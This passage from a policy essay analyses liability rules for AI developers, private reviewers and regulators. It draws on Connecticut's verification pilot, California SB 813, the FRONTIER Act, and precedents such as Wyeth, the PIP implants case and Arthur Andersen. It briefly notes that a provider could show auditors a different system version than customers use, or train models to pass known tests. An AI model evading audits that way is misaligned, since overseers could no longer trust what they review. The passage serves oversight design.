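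*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) had the opposite result. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her right forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan and some of it entered an artery. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not forbid the method of injection. The trial judge told the jurors they could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA requirements, but that it did not prove the warnings adequate. Compliance therefore had the second effect, serving as evidence of care. The jury awarded $7.4 million, and the Supreme Court ruled for Levine six to three.

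The cases came out differently mainly because Congress had written a clause limiting state requirements for devices but no such clause for prescription drugs. A second, practical difference was that Medtronic needed the FDA's permission for any design change that affected safety, whereas Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for approval. The Court added that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that manufacturers know more than the agency about the risks that emerge after a drug goes on sale.

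A frontier AI developer is more like Wyeth because it can add a safeguard or restrict a model within days, and it usually learns of failures before its reviewer does. The reviewer may also be a private firm that the developer chose. Full protection would be easier to justify if the law stopped developers from changing a model between reviews, but that would delay repairs. If Congress required approval before release, as Senator Schiff proposes, a developer would probably still face state lawsuits unless the law included a clause like the one for devices.

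### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut has chosen the first effect for some lawsuits and the second for others. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), better known as SB 5, the state's consumer protection department will approve up to five IVOs for a pilot programme, which is voluntary for developers. Each IVO that applies proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it.

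A verified developer can use its verification in court only if a private party sues over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model, and only if the harm falls within the scope that the state approved. For example, a developer whose chatbot had passed a review of whether it encouraged self-harm could not cite that review in a suit over a wrong dose of medicine. The act does not specify how much weight a jury should give a verification.

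Verification is inadmissible and creates no presumption, inference or defence when the attorney general or a state agency brings the case. This keeps a lenient private reviewer from weakening the state's enforcement.

A developer loses the benefit if it does any of the following:

- acts wilfully, wantonly or recklessly;
- materially misrepresents information to the IVO;
- fails to carry out a corrective action that the IVO required.

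These exceptions are sensible but awkward to apply. A claimant will often accuse the developer of recklessness, so a judge may have to rule on a central issue of the trial before deciding whether the jury can see the verification. Taken literally, the exceptions also cancel the whole rule on evidence for any developer they cover, including the ban on using a verification against the state. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) interprets them as making the evidence inadmissible, which is surely what lawmakers intended.

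IVOs in the pilot can check for data privacy harms, but under the act a developer cannot use the result in a suit that is only about privacy. The bank's developer might face the same problem, because a court could decide that money sent to the wrong account is a financial loss and not "property damage". Since courts can often consider such evidence under their ordinary rules, the act may in some cases leave a verified developer worse off than it would be without the act.

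No developer has yet used the rule, because the pilot was due to begin in July 2027. The legislature has since passed HB 5222, which replaces the pilot with a nearly identical one. An analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) gives the new dates as October 2027 to March 2031 and describes the same limits on evidence.

### The shield that California dropped

California's SB 813 initially proposed some of the strongest protection from liability. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have let the attorney general designate private bodies, similar to IVOs, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The committee called this "near total immunity".

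The defence would have covered deployers as well as developers. The committee imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. A deployer would be better off not investigating a certified system, because the less it knew, the harder it would be to prove intent.

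The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of care that protected only developers. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this May 2025 version. A claimant could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Claimants in a negligence case already have to bring evidence of carelessness, so the presumption might have changed few results.

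Ohio's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, contains a stronger presumption. It is a presumption against liability, not just a presumption of care, so it could also defeat claims that do not depend on carelessness. To rebut it, an injured person would need clear and convincing evidence that the defendant committed one of several listed kinds of misconduct and that this caused the injury. The list includes recklessness, misleading the IVO, hiding newly identified risks and ignoring a required repair, but not ordinary carelessness. A developer that carelessly overlooked a fault, but was honest with its IVO and did what the IVO asked, would have nearly full protection.

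By June 2026, California's SB 813 no longer offered developers protection in return for certification. The provisions listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) include neither a defence nor a presumption, but they do state that failing to meet one of the new standards does not by itself make a company liable. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the law as a voluntary framework for independent verification organizations that takes effect on 1 January.

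### How protection changes what a developer buys

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing 1,000 million dollars of harm. A safeguard that costs 2 million dollars a year cuts the chance to 0.6%, and a reviewer will certify any developer that has it. A further safeguard costs 1 million and cuts the chance to 0.3%, but the certificate does not require it. The example makes several assumptions:

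- without protection, the developer pays for the whole harm, whether or not it was careless, and has enough money to do so;
- it knows the probabilities and wants only to minimise its average yearly cost;
- the second safeguard works only in addition to the first;
- nothing else, such as its reputation or a regulator, affects the decision.

The table adds the cost of the safeguards to the damages the developer can expect to pay, in millions of dollars a year.

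| Safeguards bought | Chance of harm | Full liability | Full protection if certified | Half damages if certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Certified only | 0.6% | 2 + 6 = 8 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Both | 0.3% | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 |

With full liability, the developer buys both safeguards, because its total cost is then 6 million instead of 8 or 10 million. If certification removes all liability, the developer buys only the certified safeguard. It saves 1 million by skipping the other, which would have prevented 3 million of expected harm. The victims bear all of the remaining expected harm, which is 6 million. If certification only halves the damages, the developer still buys both safeguards.

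The share of damages a developer must face before it will buy a safeguard depends on the safeguard's cost and the harm it prevents. The second safeguard costs 1 million and prevents 3 million of expected harm, so the developer will buy it if it has to pay more than a third of the damages. A partial shield therefore does little harm when the missing safeguard is cheap and effective. It does more harm when the safeguard costs almost as much as the harm it prevents, because even a small discount on damages can change the developer's decision.

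In this example the developer would have bought the certified safeguard without any protection from liability, so full protection only made things worse. The result changes if the developer has only 300 million dollars and would go bankrupt if it had to pay more. Buying nothing now costs it an average of 3 million a year, the certified safeguard alone costs 3.8 million and both safeguards cost 3.9 million, so it buys neither. With full protection, it would buy the certified safeguard for 2 million, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.6%. Halving the damages would not help, because 500 million is still more than it has.

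This is the best economic argument for a strong shield, since the worst AI accidents could cost more than any developer owns. But the shield leaves victims with nothing, whereas without it they could at least have collected 300 million from the bankrupt developer.

Nobody can measure the probability of an AI disaster this precisely, and real rules do not offer a fixed discount. Connecticut's rule is closest to the last column because a verification may reduce the chance that a jury finds the developer careless. The discount could shrink if the jury learned that the developer had rejected a cheap and effective safeguard. Ohio's rule is closer to full protection, but it would require the developer to tell the IVO about known shortcomings in its safeguards, and the IVO could then insist on the second safeguard.

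### Whether developers need a shield

Supporters of a shield argue that developers need a reason to accept outside review that the law does not require. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs and sponsored California's SB 813, describes Connecticut's "evidentiary support" as a meaningful incentive to take part. Fathom takes no donations from companies, but the Judiciary Committee noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier under SB 813, so it had an interest in making certification valuable.

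If Fathom is right about Connecticut, a much weaker reward than immunity may be enough to attract companies. California's experience also raises doubts about whether immunity would attract them. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet opposed SB 813 when it offered the full defence, partly because they found its standards unclear and thought it excluded industry expertise. OpenAI supported the bill in September 2026, after that defence had been removed. But supporting a voluntary law is easier than submitting a model for review. The number of companies that took part in Connecticut's pilot would be better evidence, and the official evaluation may consider it.

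Supporters also want legal certainty. A developer cannot easily predict what a jury will consider reasonable for a new technology, and fear of an unpredictable verdict could keep a useful product off the market. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, says the Connecticut model gives industry "the certainty it needs to build responsibly". But a jury can disregard the evidence that Connecticut's rule lets a developer present, which limits the certainty it provides, so this argument better supports a strong presumption. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, responded to SB 813 by arguing that courts already decide what counts as reasonable care and can take good private standards into account. In their view, a shield matters most when the standards are poor, because it would stop a court from disregarding them.

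A shield could also make developers more open with reviewers. A company may hesitate to hand over records of near misses if a claimant's lawyer might later use them to show that it knew of a danger. Connecticut and Ohio take the benefit away from a developer that misleads its IVO, which gives developers some legal reason to be honest. But an injured person would have to discover the deception, and the proof would probably be in the developer's own files. In Ohio she would also have to meet the higher standard of proof. Lawmakers could instead keep documents prepared for a reviewer out of court, as some American states have done for environmental audits. This would encourage openness without excusing careless conduct, but it could also deny victims the best evidence.

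Critics argue that a liability shield encourages developers to do only the minimum. The law professor Gabriel Weil writes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that liability gives a developer reason to reduce risk by any cost-effective means, whereas a shield rewards only the steps required to get it. The developer in the example does only the minimum when it skips the second safeguard.

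Supporters can reply that an IVO can raise its requirements as the technology improves. Gillian Hadfield, the economist and legal scholar who developed the idea of licensed private regulators, favours having the government set safety outcomes and experts verify them. If the IVO in the example required the second safeguard, the developer would buy it even with full protection. This works only if the IVO learns of the safeguard and is willing to require it. The developer will often know first, and with full protection it has little reason to tell the IVO about a safeguard it would then have to buy.

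Weil doubts that IVOs would be willing to demand it. Developers would usually choose and pay them, as bond issuers do with credit rating agencies, and a shield would make this conflict of interest worse because a lenient pass would then protect the developer from lawsuits as well as improve its reputation. Supporters answer that the state can remove bad IVOs. Connecticut can suspend an IVO if its process is ineffective, or if a material deficiency in its review leads to a verified model causing the harm the review was meant to prevent. Weil replies that a government able to judge the reviewers this well would have much less need to outsource the reviews. That goes a little too far, since officials may be able to spot a bad review without being able to carry out a good one. The repeat measurements in Gujarat, for example, exposed bad reviews of chimneys. But Weil is right that the state would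 often discover a lenient AI reviewer only after an accident.

Fathom compares its model to product safety certification, and supporters often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which has certified electrical products for more than a century. Weil points out that the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it could burn, so they want its certification to be honest. But much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never chose the product. The pedestrian in the committee's example had no say in which software the company bought or who certified it.

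Those people would bear the losses that a liability shield covers. Under the original SB 813, if a court counted the missing money as property damage, the bank's customers could not recover their 10 million dollars from either the developer or the bank through a negligence suit. The later presumption covered only developers, so the customers could have sued the bank without having to overcome it. Connecticut's rule would allow claims against both. Weil would go further by giving developers no immunity and requiring them to carry insurance for the harm they cause.

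## What happens to a reviewer that misses a danger

The bank's customers might also try to sue the reviewer that passed the agent. What the reviewer deserves depends on why it passed the agent despite the fault. It may have been careless, for example if its test plan covered payments abroad but its staff forgot to run those tests. It may have been dishonest, if staff ran the tests, saw money go to the wrong accounts and left the results out of the report to keep the client. Or it may have used sound methods that could not have found the fault, because the agent failed only under conditions that no tester yet knew how to reproduce.

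A careless reviewer should compensate the people it harmed, and its regulator can suspend it until it fixes its procedures. A dishonest reviewer should face prosecution and lose its licence permanently. Punishing a reviewer whose sound methods failed would achieve little, since no penalty could have made it find the fault. The reviewer should still stop issuing certificates based on those methods, so it may lose business without having done anything wrong.

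A certificate looks the same whichever of these things happened, so investigators need the reviewer's test plan, raw results and internal messages to find out which one did. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would require IVOs to keep their unredacted reports and supporting materials for at least five years.

### Reputation as a check on reviewers

Legal scholars call an auditor a "gatekeeper" because it can stop a client's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. If a company needs audited accounts to sell its shares, an auditor that won't sign them can keep a fraud off the market. Reinier Kraakman and John Coffee, two American law professors who developed the theory, explained that an auditor would refuse because it usually gains much less from a fraud than the client does and could lose a reputation it built with many other clients. A US appeals court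 used this reasoning in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), when it rejected a fraud claim against an auditor. The court argued that two years of fees from one client could not approach what the firm would lose if people thought it covered up fraud.

A reviewer has less incentive to report honestly when one client provides a larger share of its profit. Suppose a reviewer earns a profit of 10 million dollars a year from 25 equal clients, and one of them will leave unless the reviewer softens a report. Refusing would cost the reviewer 0.4 million dollars. If it softens the report and the public finds out, it loses the whole 10 million. Softening therefore pays only if the chance of discovery is below 4%. If the same client provided half of the profit, softening would pay whenever the chance was below 50%.

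In *AI Gatekeepers* (2026), Katja Langenbucher, a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt, reviews other weaknesses in the theory. Outsiders often cannot tell, even afterwards, that a gatekeeper did bad work. Individuals within a firm may have more to gain from pleasing a client than the firm does. Some AI reviewers are start-ups that have no reputation to lose yet and may attract clients by being lenient. Established audit firms have a reputation, but they may want to sell consulting to the companies they review.

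People are especially unlikely to discover a reviewer's mistake when the danger is a rare catastrophe. If a reviewer wrongly passes a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, there is about a 90% chance that no disaster will happen in ten years. The reviewer's reputation could even improve during that time.

### Negligence or strict liability

Since reputation can fail, scholars have argued about how much liability to add. Some would make gatekeepers pay only for negligence and leave the rest to public supervision. Frank Partnoy, another American law professor, favoured a modified form of strict liability, in which a gatekeeper would pay an agreed share of the damages its client owed for fraud, even if the gatekeeper had not been careless. Coffee criticised this plan and proposed limiting the gatekeeper's liability to a multiple of the client's fees.

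Strict liability spares courts from deciding what a careful review looks like, but a reviewer might have to pay far more than its fee. Suppose a reviewer charges 2 million dollars to examine a model. Even after a competent review, the model has a 1% chance of causing 1 billion dollars of harm, and the reviewer must pay for all of it. Its expected loss is 10 million dollars, five times its fee, so no reviewer with enough money to pay would take the job. It could charge more than 10 million dollars, but it would then be acting largely as the developer's insurer.

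A reviewer with only 5 million dollars in assets might still accept, because it cannot lose more than it owns, which limits its expected loss to 50,000 dollars. Uncapped strict liability could therefore drive away the reviewers that can compensate victims and leave those that cannot. A cap at ten times the fee limits the payment to 20 million dollars and the expected loss to 200,000 dollars, which a reviewer could cover from its fee. Partnoy's approach would have the same effect if the agreed share were 2%.

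A cap also gives the reviewer less reason to look harder. The table adds an optional test that costs $1 million and would cut the chance of harm to 0.5%. The figures are the test's cost plus the reviewer's expected damages, in millions of dollars.

| Liability rule | Without the extra test | With the extra test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no cap | 0 + 10 = 10 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Strict liability, capped at 20 million | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
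| Negligence, if courts expect the test | 0 + 5 = 5 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Negligence, if courts do not expect it | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Without a cap, the reviewer turns down the work because it would lose money whether or not it ran the test. With a cap, it takes the work and skips the test, which would have prevented 5 million dollars of expected harm. A negligence rule produces the best result if courts know about the test and expect careful reviewers to run it. A reviewer that skips the test then has to pay in the half of cases where the test would have revealed the danger, so running it is cheaper. If courts don't know about the test, a negligence rule gives the reviewer no reason to run it. The choice between the two rules therefore depends largely on how well a court can judge a review.

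Negligence law may also prevent victims from suing the reviewer. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on the audited accounts of a company that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court refused to let the lender sue the auditor for negligence, partly because anyone who read careless accounts might then claim any amount. American courts have been more willing to allow claims for physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. The bank's customers lost only money, so their claim against the reviewer would be closer to the lender's.

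### The implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

European courts faced the same question about a notified body. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants and sold them worldwide. EU law required an outside assessment, so PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, as its notified body. TÜV had to assess PIP's quality system, examine its design documents and check periodically that PIP still followed the approved system. It did not have to analyse the silicone in finished implants.

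The documents described an approved medical gel, but PIP filled many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted ordering staff to hide the truth from TÜV's inspectors. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went into liquidation, and in 2013 a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison.

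Because PIP could no longer pay, many women sought compensation from TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had had her implants removed, sued TÜV for 40,000 euros. She argued that it should have made unannounced visits and that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required.

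In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. The body did have to take further steps if it had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court accepted that notified bodies' work was meant to protect patients, but it left national law to decide when a patient could claim compensation.

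The German and French courts then reached opposite results on TÜV's liability, even though, as Langenbucher points out, they were judging the same conduct under the same EU directive. The Bundesgerichtshof held in 2017 that TÜV had done what EU law required and could rely on PIP's documents. It later accepted that patients might be able to bring tort claims against notified bodies in other circumstances, although they had no claim under the contract between the manufacturer and the reviewer. In France, a commercial court found TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021.

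The case is hard to classify as one kind of failure. TÜV did not take part in the fraud, and its checks could not have revealed the silicone while PIP hid it, but an ordinary comparison of invoices with production might have. The courts disagreed about whether a careful reviewer had to make that comparison. EU law has since removed part of this doubt by requiring notified bodies to visit medical device makers unannounced.

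The AI Act leaves similar room for disagreement. It requires notified bodies to audit a provider's quality management periodically, but does not expressly require the audits to be unannounced. A provider could therefore prepare for an audit as PIP did, for example by showing the reviewer a different version of its system from the one customers use.

The Act also requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance but does not specify whose claims the insurance must cover. Langenbucher thinks it was probably meant to cover claims by the provider, not by victims. The EU's revised rules on defective products treat AI providers as manufacturers but do not extend to notified bodies, so a person harmed by certified AI would again depend on national law for a claim against the body that certified it.

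### The case against strict liability for AI reviewers

Langenbucher argues that strict liability would suit AI reviewers even less than financial auditors, although it would replace these uneven results with the same answer for victims in every country. An auditor checks accounts against established rules, whereas experts still disagree about what "fairness" or "explainability" means. A reviewer might apply a reasonable test for bias today and learn in three years that experts prefer another. Under strict liability, it could have to pay for harm that only the later test would have predicted. Insurers would struggle to price that risk, and reviewers might demand costly precautions of little value in response.

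Her other main objection is that the public may read a certificate as approval of a whole product, although the reviewer examined only one question, such as bias, and saw only part of the data. The developer knows more and can usually prevent the harm more cheaply. This objection weakens as reviewers gain more access. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act could ask for unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to judge a developer's safeguards as a whole. The developer would still be better placed to repair the system, but the IVO would find it harder to argue that it had seen too little.

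Instead of strict liability, Langenbucher proposes licensing reviewers under rules like those for notified bodies and making them publish their methods. Each client would receive a short certificate or score, so its trade secrets would stay private. She also wants companies to give reviewers a contact on or near the board who understands AI and can protect them from pressure from managers. She admits that publication could make a reviewer's methods less valuable and fix standards too early. It could also help developers train their models to pass a known test, so reviewers of frontier models would have to keep the exact questions secret.

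Her argument is convincing against strict liability but weaker against liability for negligence. Unsettled science does not excuse a reviewer that forgets to run half of its own test plan. Licensing and published methods would help here by giving a court a written standard to compare the reviewer's work with.

### Arthur Andersen and the regulator for auditors

The United States chose supervision over wider liability after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. In October 2001, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began asking questions, Andersen staff shredded large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped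 auditing listed companies that August.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had almost disappeared. It had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, most of whom had never worked on Enron. Its clients now had four large audit firms to choose from instead of five. When prosecutors investigated one of the four, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters in 2005, they agreed to postpone and eventually drop the charge in return for $456 million and reforms. Another conviction could have left large companies with only three firms.

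A regulator can punish a reviewer without leaving its current clients unreviewed if it has penalties between a fine and closure. After Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted in 2020 that 1.9 billion euros were missing, Germany's audit regulator investigated its auditor, EY. In 2023 it fined EY 500,000 euros and barred it from taking on new public-interest clients, such as listed companies, for two years. EY could keep its existing clients. An AI regulator could use the same penalty on a careless reviewer.

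Andersen's collapse also discredited the accounting profession's practice of reviewing itself. Deloitte, a rival firm, had given Andersen a clean report in a peer review only weeks after Enron went bankrupt. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that the SEC supervises. The PCAOB sets standards for auditors of listed companies and inspects their work, annually for the largest firms. It can fine firms, bar individuals and revoke a firm's right to audit listed companies.

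Some evidence suggests that these inspections help. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with auditors in countries whose governments kept its inspectors out. Those open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and warned more often that a client might fail, though the countries may have differed in other ways too. But auditors can try to cheat the inspectors. KPMG paid the SEC 50 million dollars in 2019, partly because staff had used leaked lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect.

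Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It would be a nonprofit able to pay more than a government agency, but governments would have final approval of its standards. It could accredit reviewers, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. A second reviewer with the same access might repeat an audit to see whether the conclusions match. To make the body harder to capture, Brundage and colleagues suggest several sources of funding and a board that more than one government helps appoint, with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries.

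Such a body could discover a careless review before anyone was hurt, while a court has to wait for the rare disaster that reveals a bad certificate. But like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, it would be better at catching careless work than at catching a mistaken method that the whole field shares.

### Immunity and licences in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's July text relies on licensing and largely rules out lawsuits against IVOs. If a model caused one of the catastrophes the bill covers, nobody could sue an IVO that was licensed when it assessed the model, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The claimant would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. An earlier discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan also shielded IVOs from liability, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*.

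The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects vaccine makers during public health emergencies. An IVO meets the definition only if it acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. A reckless IVO could therefore escape liability. An IVO that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

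Claimants would also have trouble getting evidence. They could not demand the IVO's documents before it had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court ruled on any such request. The reports the IVO sent to the government would be exempt from freedom of information requests. An injured person would therefore have to describe the misconduct convincingly before seeing the records most likely to prove it.

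The exception does not cover property damage. If an IVO deliberately hid a danger and the model then destroyed $2 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue the IVO. The bill forbids IVOs from making knowing misstatements but sets no fine for doing so, although it sets daily fines for developers. Prosecutors could still charge the IVO under the general federal law against lying to a federal agency.

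The immunity covers only catastrophes, so an IVO would have none in the bank case, where the loss was 10 million dollars. It might have to pay for a small error but not an enormous one. The bill's yearly compliance auditors would get no immunity either. It is unclear from the bill whether specialists who carry out part of an IVO's assessment would share its immunity.

The licence rules are much stricter. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, or if the IVO departed seriously from that plan or lost its independence from the AI industry. The IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. In that case, it could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended adequate repairs, and that the developer's failure to make them was to blame.

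This amounts to strict liability with a licence at stake instead of money. A careful IVO could lose its licence over a danger that no existing method could have found. The regulator could revoke the licence on proof of inadequate safeguards, without waiting for a disaster. The bill separately requires revocation when new technology makes an IVO's methods obsolete, which is a sensible way to end reviews that have stopped working, without accusing anyone of misconduct. Fathom welcomes the power to revoke a licence when a reviewer's work "does not hold up in the field".

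The threat of losing its licence could lead an IVO to list every conceivable weakness, so that it can later point to a warning. Developers and officials might then miss the serious warnings among the trivial ones. The requirement to recommend adequate repairs limits this tactic, since a vague warning would not save the licence.

The penalty may also be too severe to use. If only three IVOs could examine the largest developers, revoking one licence would leave those developers with two, much as Andersen's collapse left companies with fewer auditors. The bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand. The Under Secretary's rules on corrective action might allow milder steps, such as a suspension or a ban on new clients, which would be more credible penalties for an ordinary careless mistake.

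Hashim and colleagues do not discuss whether Trahan's revised bill keeps the July rules on immunity and licences.

### Whether the immunity goes too far

Reviewers have good reason to want some protection from liability. Brundage and colleagues point out that reviewers usually have much less money than developers, and that the damages could be out of proportion to their fees and their part in the harm. Reviewers facing that risk might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, where an outside opinion is most valuable. Brundage and colleagues still recommend against blanket immunity. They want protection to depend on whether the reviewer followed established good practice, and they warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the reviewer is liable.

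The main objection to immunity is that victims lose a defendant. In a catastrophe, this may cost them less than it seems, because an IVO worth $50 million could pay only a small part of a $10 billion loss. Victims could still sue the developer, but the reviewer's money matters more if the developer is bankrupt, as PIP was, or if a state also protects developers that have passed a review, as the Ohio bill would. A lawsuit can also uncover documents that show why a review failed, which helps other reviewers even if the victims recover little.

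The July bill protects IVOs more than the argument about ruinous damages requires. A cap on damages would address that problem without excusing recklessness. Congress could make IVOs liable for negligence up to a multiple of their fee, require insurance for that amount and remove the cap for deliberate deception. German law already varies an auditor's liability with the degree of fault. After the Wirecard scandal, as Langenbucher recounts, Germany raised the liability caps and abolished them for gross negligence, though only for claims by the company that hired the auditor.

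### Protection for testing a system

Reviewers can also get into legal trouble for running tests. To find out whether a model will help someone build a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help, which may break the developer's terms of service. The developer could suspend her account or sue her. Brundage and colleagues favour a safe harbour from both lawsuits and account suspensions for researchers who test in good faith, disclose problems responsibly and do not steal or misuse sensitive information. Developers could offer most of this protection in their own terms without waiting for a new law.

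A safe harbour for testing is easier to defend than immunity for a wrong conclusion. It increases the chance that someone will find a danger, and it takes no compensation away from victims. It would help independent researchers most, because an IVO would already have a legal right to examine the developer's systems.

An IVO might still worry about a lawsuit from the developer. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that sues its auditor after an honest report makes the company's share price fall. The July bill's immunity applies only to losses from a catastrophe. It would protect an IVO that wrongly passed a dangerous model, but a developer could still sue for lost sales after the IVO correctly reported the danger.

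## How regulators answer when supervision fails

The regulator in the bank case licensed the reviewer that passed the agent. Suppose two other banks had already complained about that reviewer's work and the regulator had done nothing. The customers who lost money might reasonably blame the regulator too, but a lawsuit against it would probably fail. American and European courts reject most claims for careless supervision, so regulators answer mainly to legislatures and public auditors.

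### Why victims rarely win against a regulator

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government when its employees are negligent, but it exempts "discretionary" functions. If an official had a choice, and the choice involved public policy, the government is not liable even if the official chose badly.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) shows the limit of this exception. In 1979, two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz took an oral polio vaccine and caught a severe case of polio. His family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without required test data and had later released a batch that did not meet safety standards. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* argued that the exception bars any claim over negligence in carrying out a safety programme. The justices unanimously disagreed, reasoning that the exception does not protect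 officials who ignore a rule specifying exactly what they must do, because such a rule leaves them no choice to make.

Most supervision leaves more room for judgement. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court barred claims over a fatal fire on a Boeing 707 because aviation officials had chosen to spot-check the manufacturer's work instead of inspecting everything. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), it applied the discretionary function exception to the actions of officials who had involved themselves in the daily running of a failing savings bank.

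An AI regulator's liability would therefore depend on how precisely the legislature wrote its duties. If a statute required the regulator to obtain a reviewer's test plan before licensing the reviewer, and an official issued the licence without the plan, the bank's customers could rely on *Berkovitz*. If the regulator had 20 reviewers to supervise and inspected only three, not including the careless one, *Varig* would probably protect it.

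European law reaches a similar result based on whom supervision is meant to protect. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, recounts the case of Peter Paul, who had about 131,000 marks (67,000 euros) on deposit at BVH, a small German bank. The German supervisor licensed BVH in 1987 and investigated its finances in 1991, 1995 and 1997 before withdrawing the licence. A German court awarded Paul 20,000 euros because Germany had been late in applying an EU directive on deposit guarantees. He sought the rest, arguing that the supervisor should have acted sooner, but under German law the supervisor worked only in the public interest and owed individual depositors nothing.

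The EU's Court of Justice accepted that rule in 2004. Its press release, *None of the directives on banking law confers on individuals the right* (2004), adds the condition that depositors must receive the compensation due under the guarantee directive. People harmed by AI have no such guaranteed minimum, so a lawyer could argue that the ruling should not extend to AI regulators. The ruling also concerned a failure to supervise, whereas in 2022 the same court held that a central bank can be liable to investors whose securities it had itself cancelled, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU clarifies limits of a central bank's liability*.

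There are good reasons to protect regulators from lawsuits. A regulator with limited staff must decide which warnings to follow up, and after an accident a court may focus on one warning and overlook the many others that came to nothing. Officials who fear lawsuits might also block useful products. Victims often sue the regulator because the company has no money left, which makes taxpayers pay for the company's wrongdoing. By 2005 most bank failures in Europe seemed to lead to such a claim, according to *Do not attack the watchdog! Banking supervisor's liability after Peter Paul* (2005).

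The main objection to this protection is that a company can go to court if a regulator refuses to approve its product, while people injured by a bad approval usually cannot recover damages. An official who wants to avoid litigation therefore has more reason to approve than to refuse. The protection also covers a regulator that ignored obvious warnings as fully as one that made a difficult choice. French courts let depositors recover from the state when the banking supervisor committed a serious fault. That rule would suit AI better than near-total immunity because it allows for honest mistakes and still gives victims a claim in the worst cases.

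### What takes the place of a lawsuit

German courts rejected investors' claims against BaFin, the country's financial regulator, after Wirecard collapsed. Besides missing the fraud, BaFin had in 2019 temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who were investigating the company. A parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers in public, the finance minister removed BaFin's president in 2021, and parliament gave BaFin stronger powers to examine company accounts. These measures held BaFin to account in Bovens's sense but did not compensate the investors.

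A legislative inquiry can demand documents and testimony that a private claimant might never obtain. But it usually starts after a scandal, and politicians from the governing party may try to protect the minister. Permanent auditors can find a weak regulator earlier. In the United States, an inspector general audits a government department from within. *EBSA Faced Challenges Enforcing Compliance with Mental Health Parity Laws and Requirements* (2025), by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, examines how well one of the department's agencies polices health insurance. However, the president can dismiss inspectors general, and Donald Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

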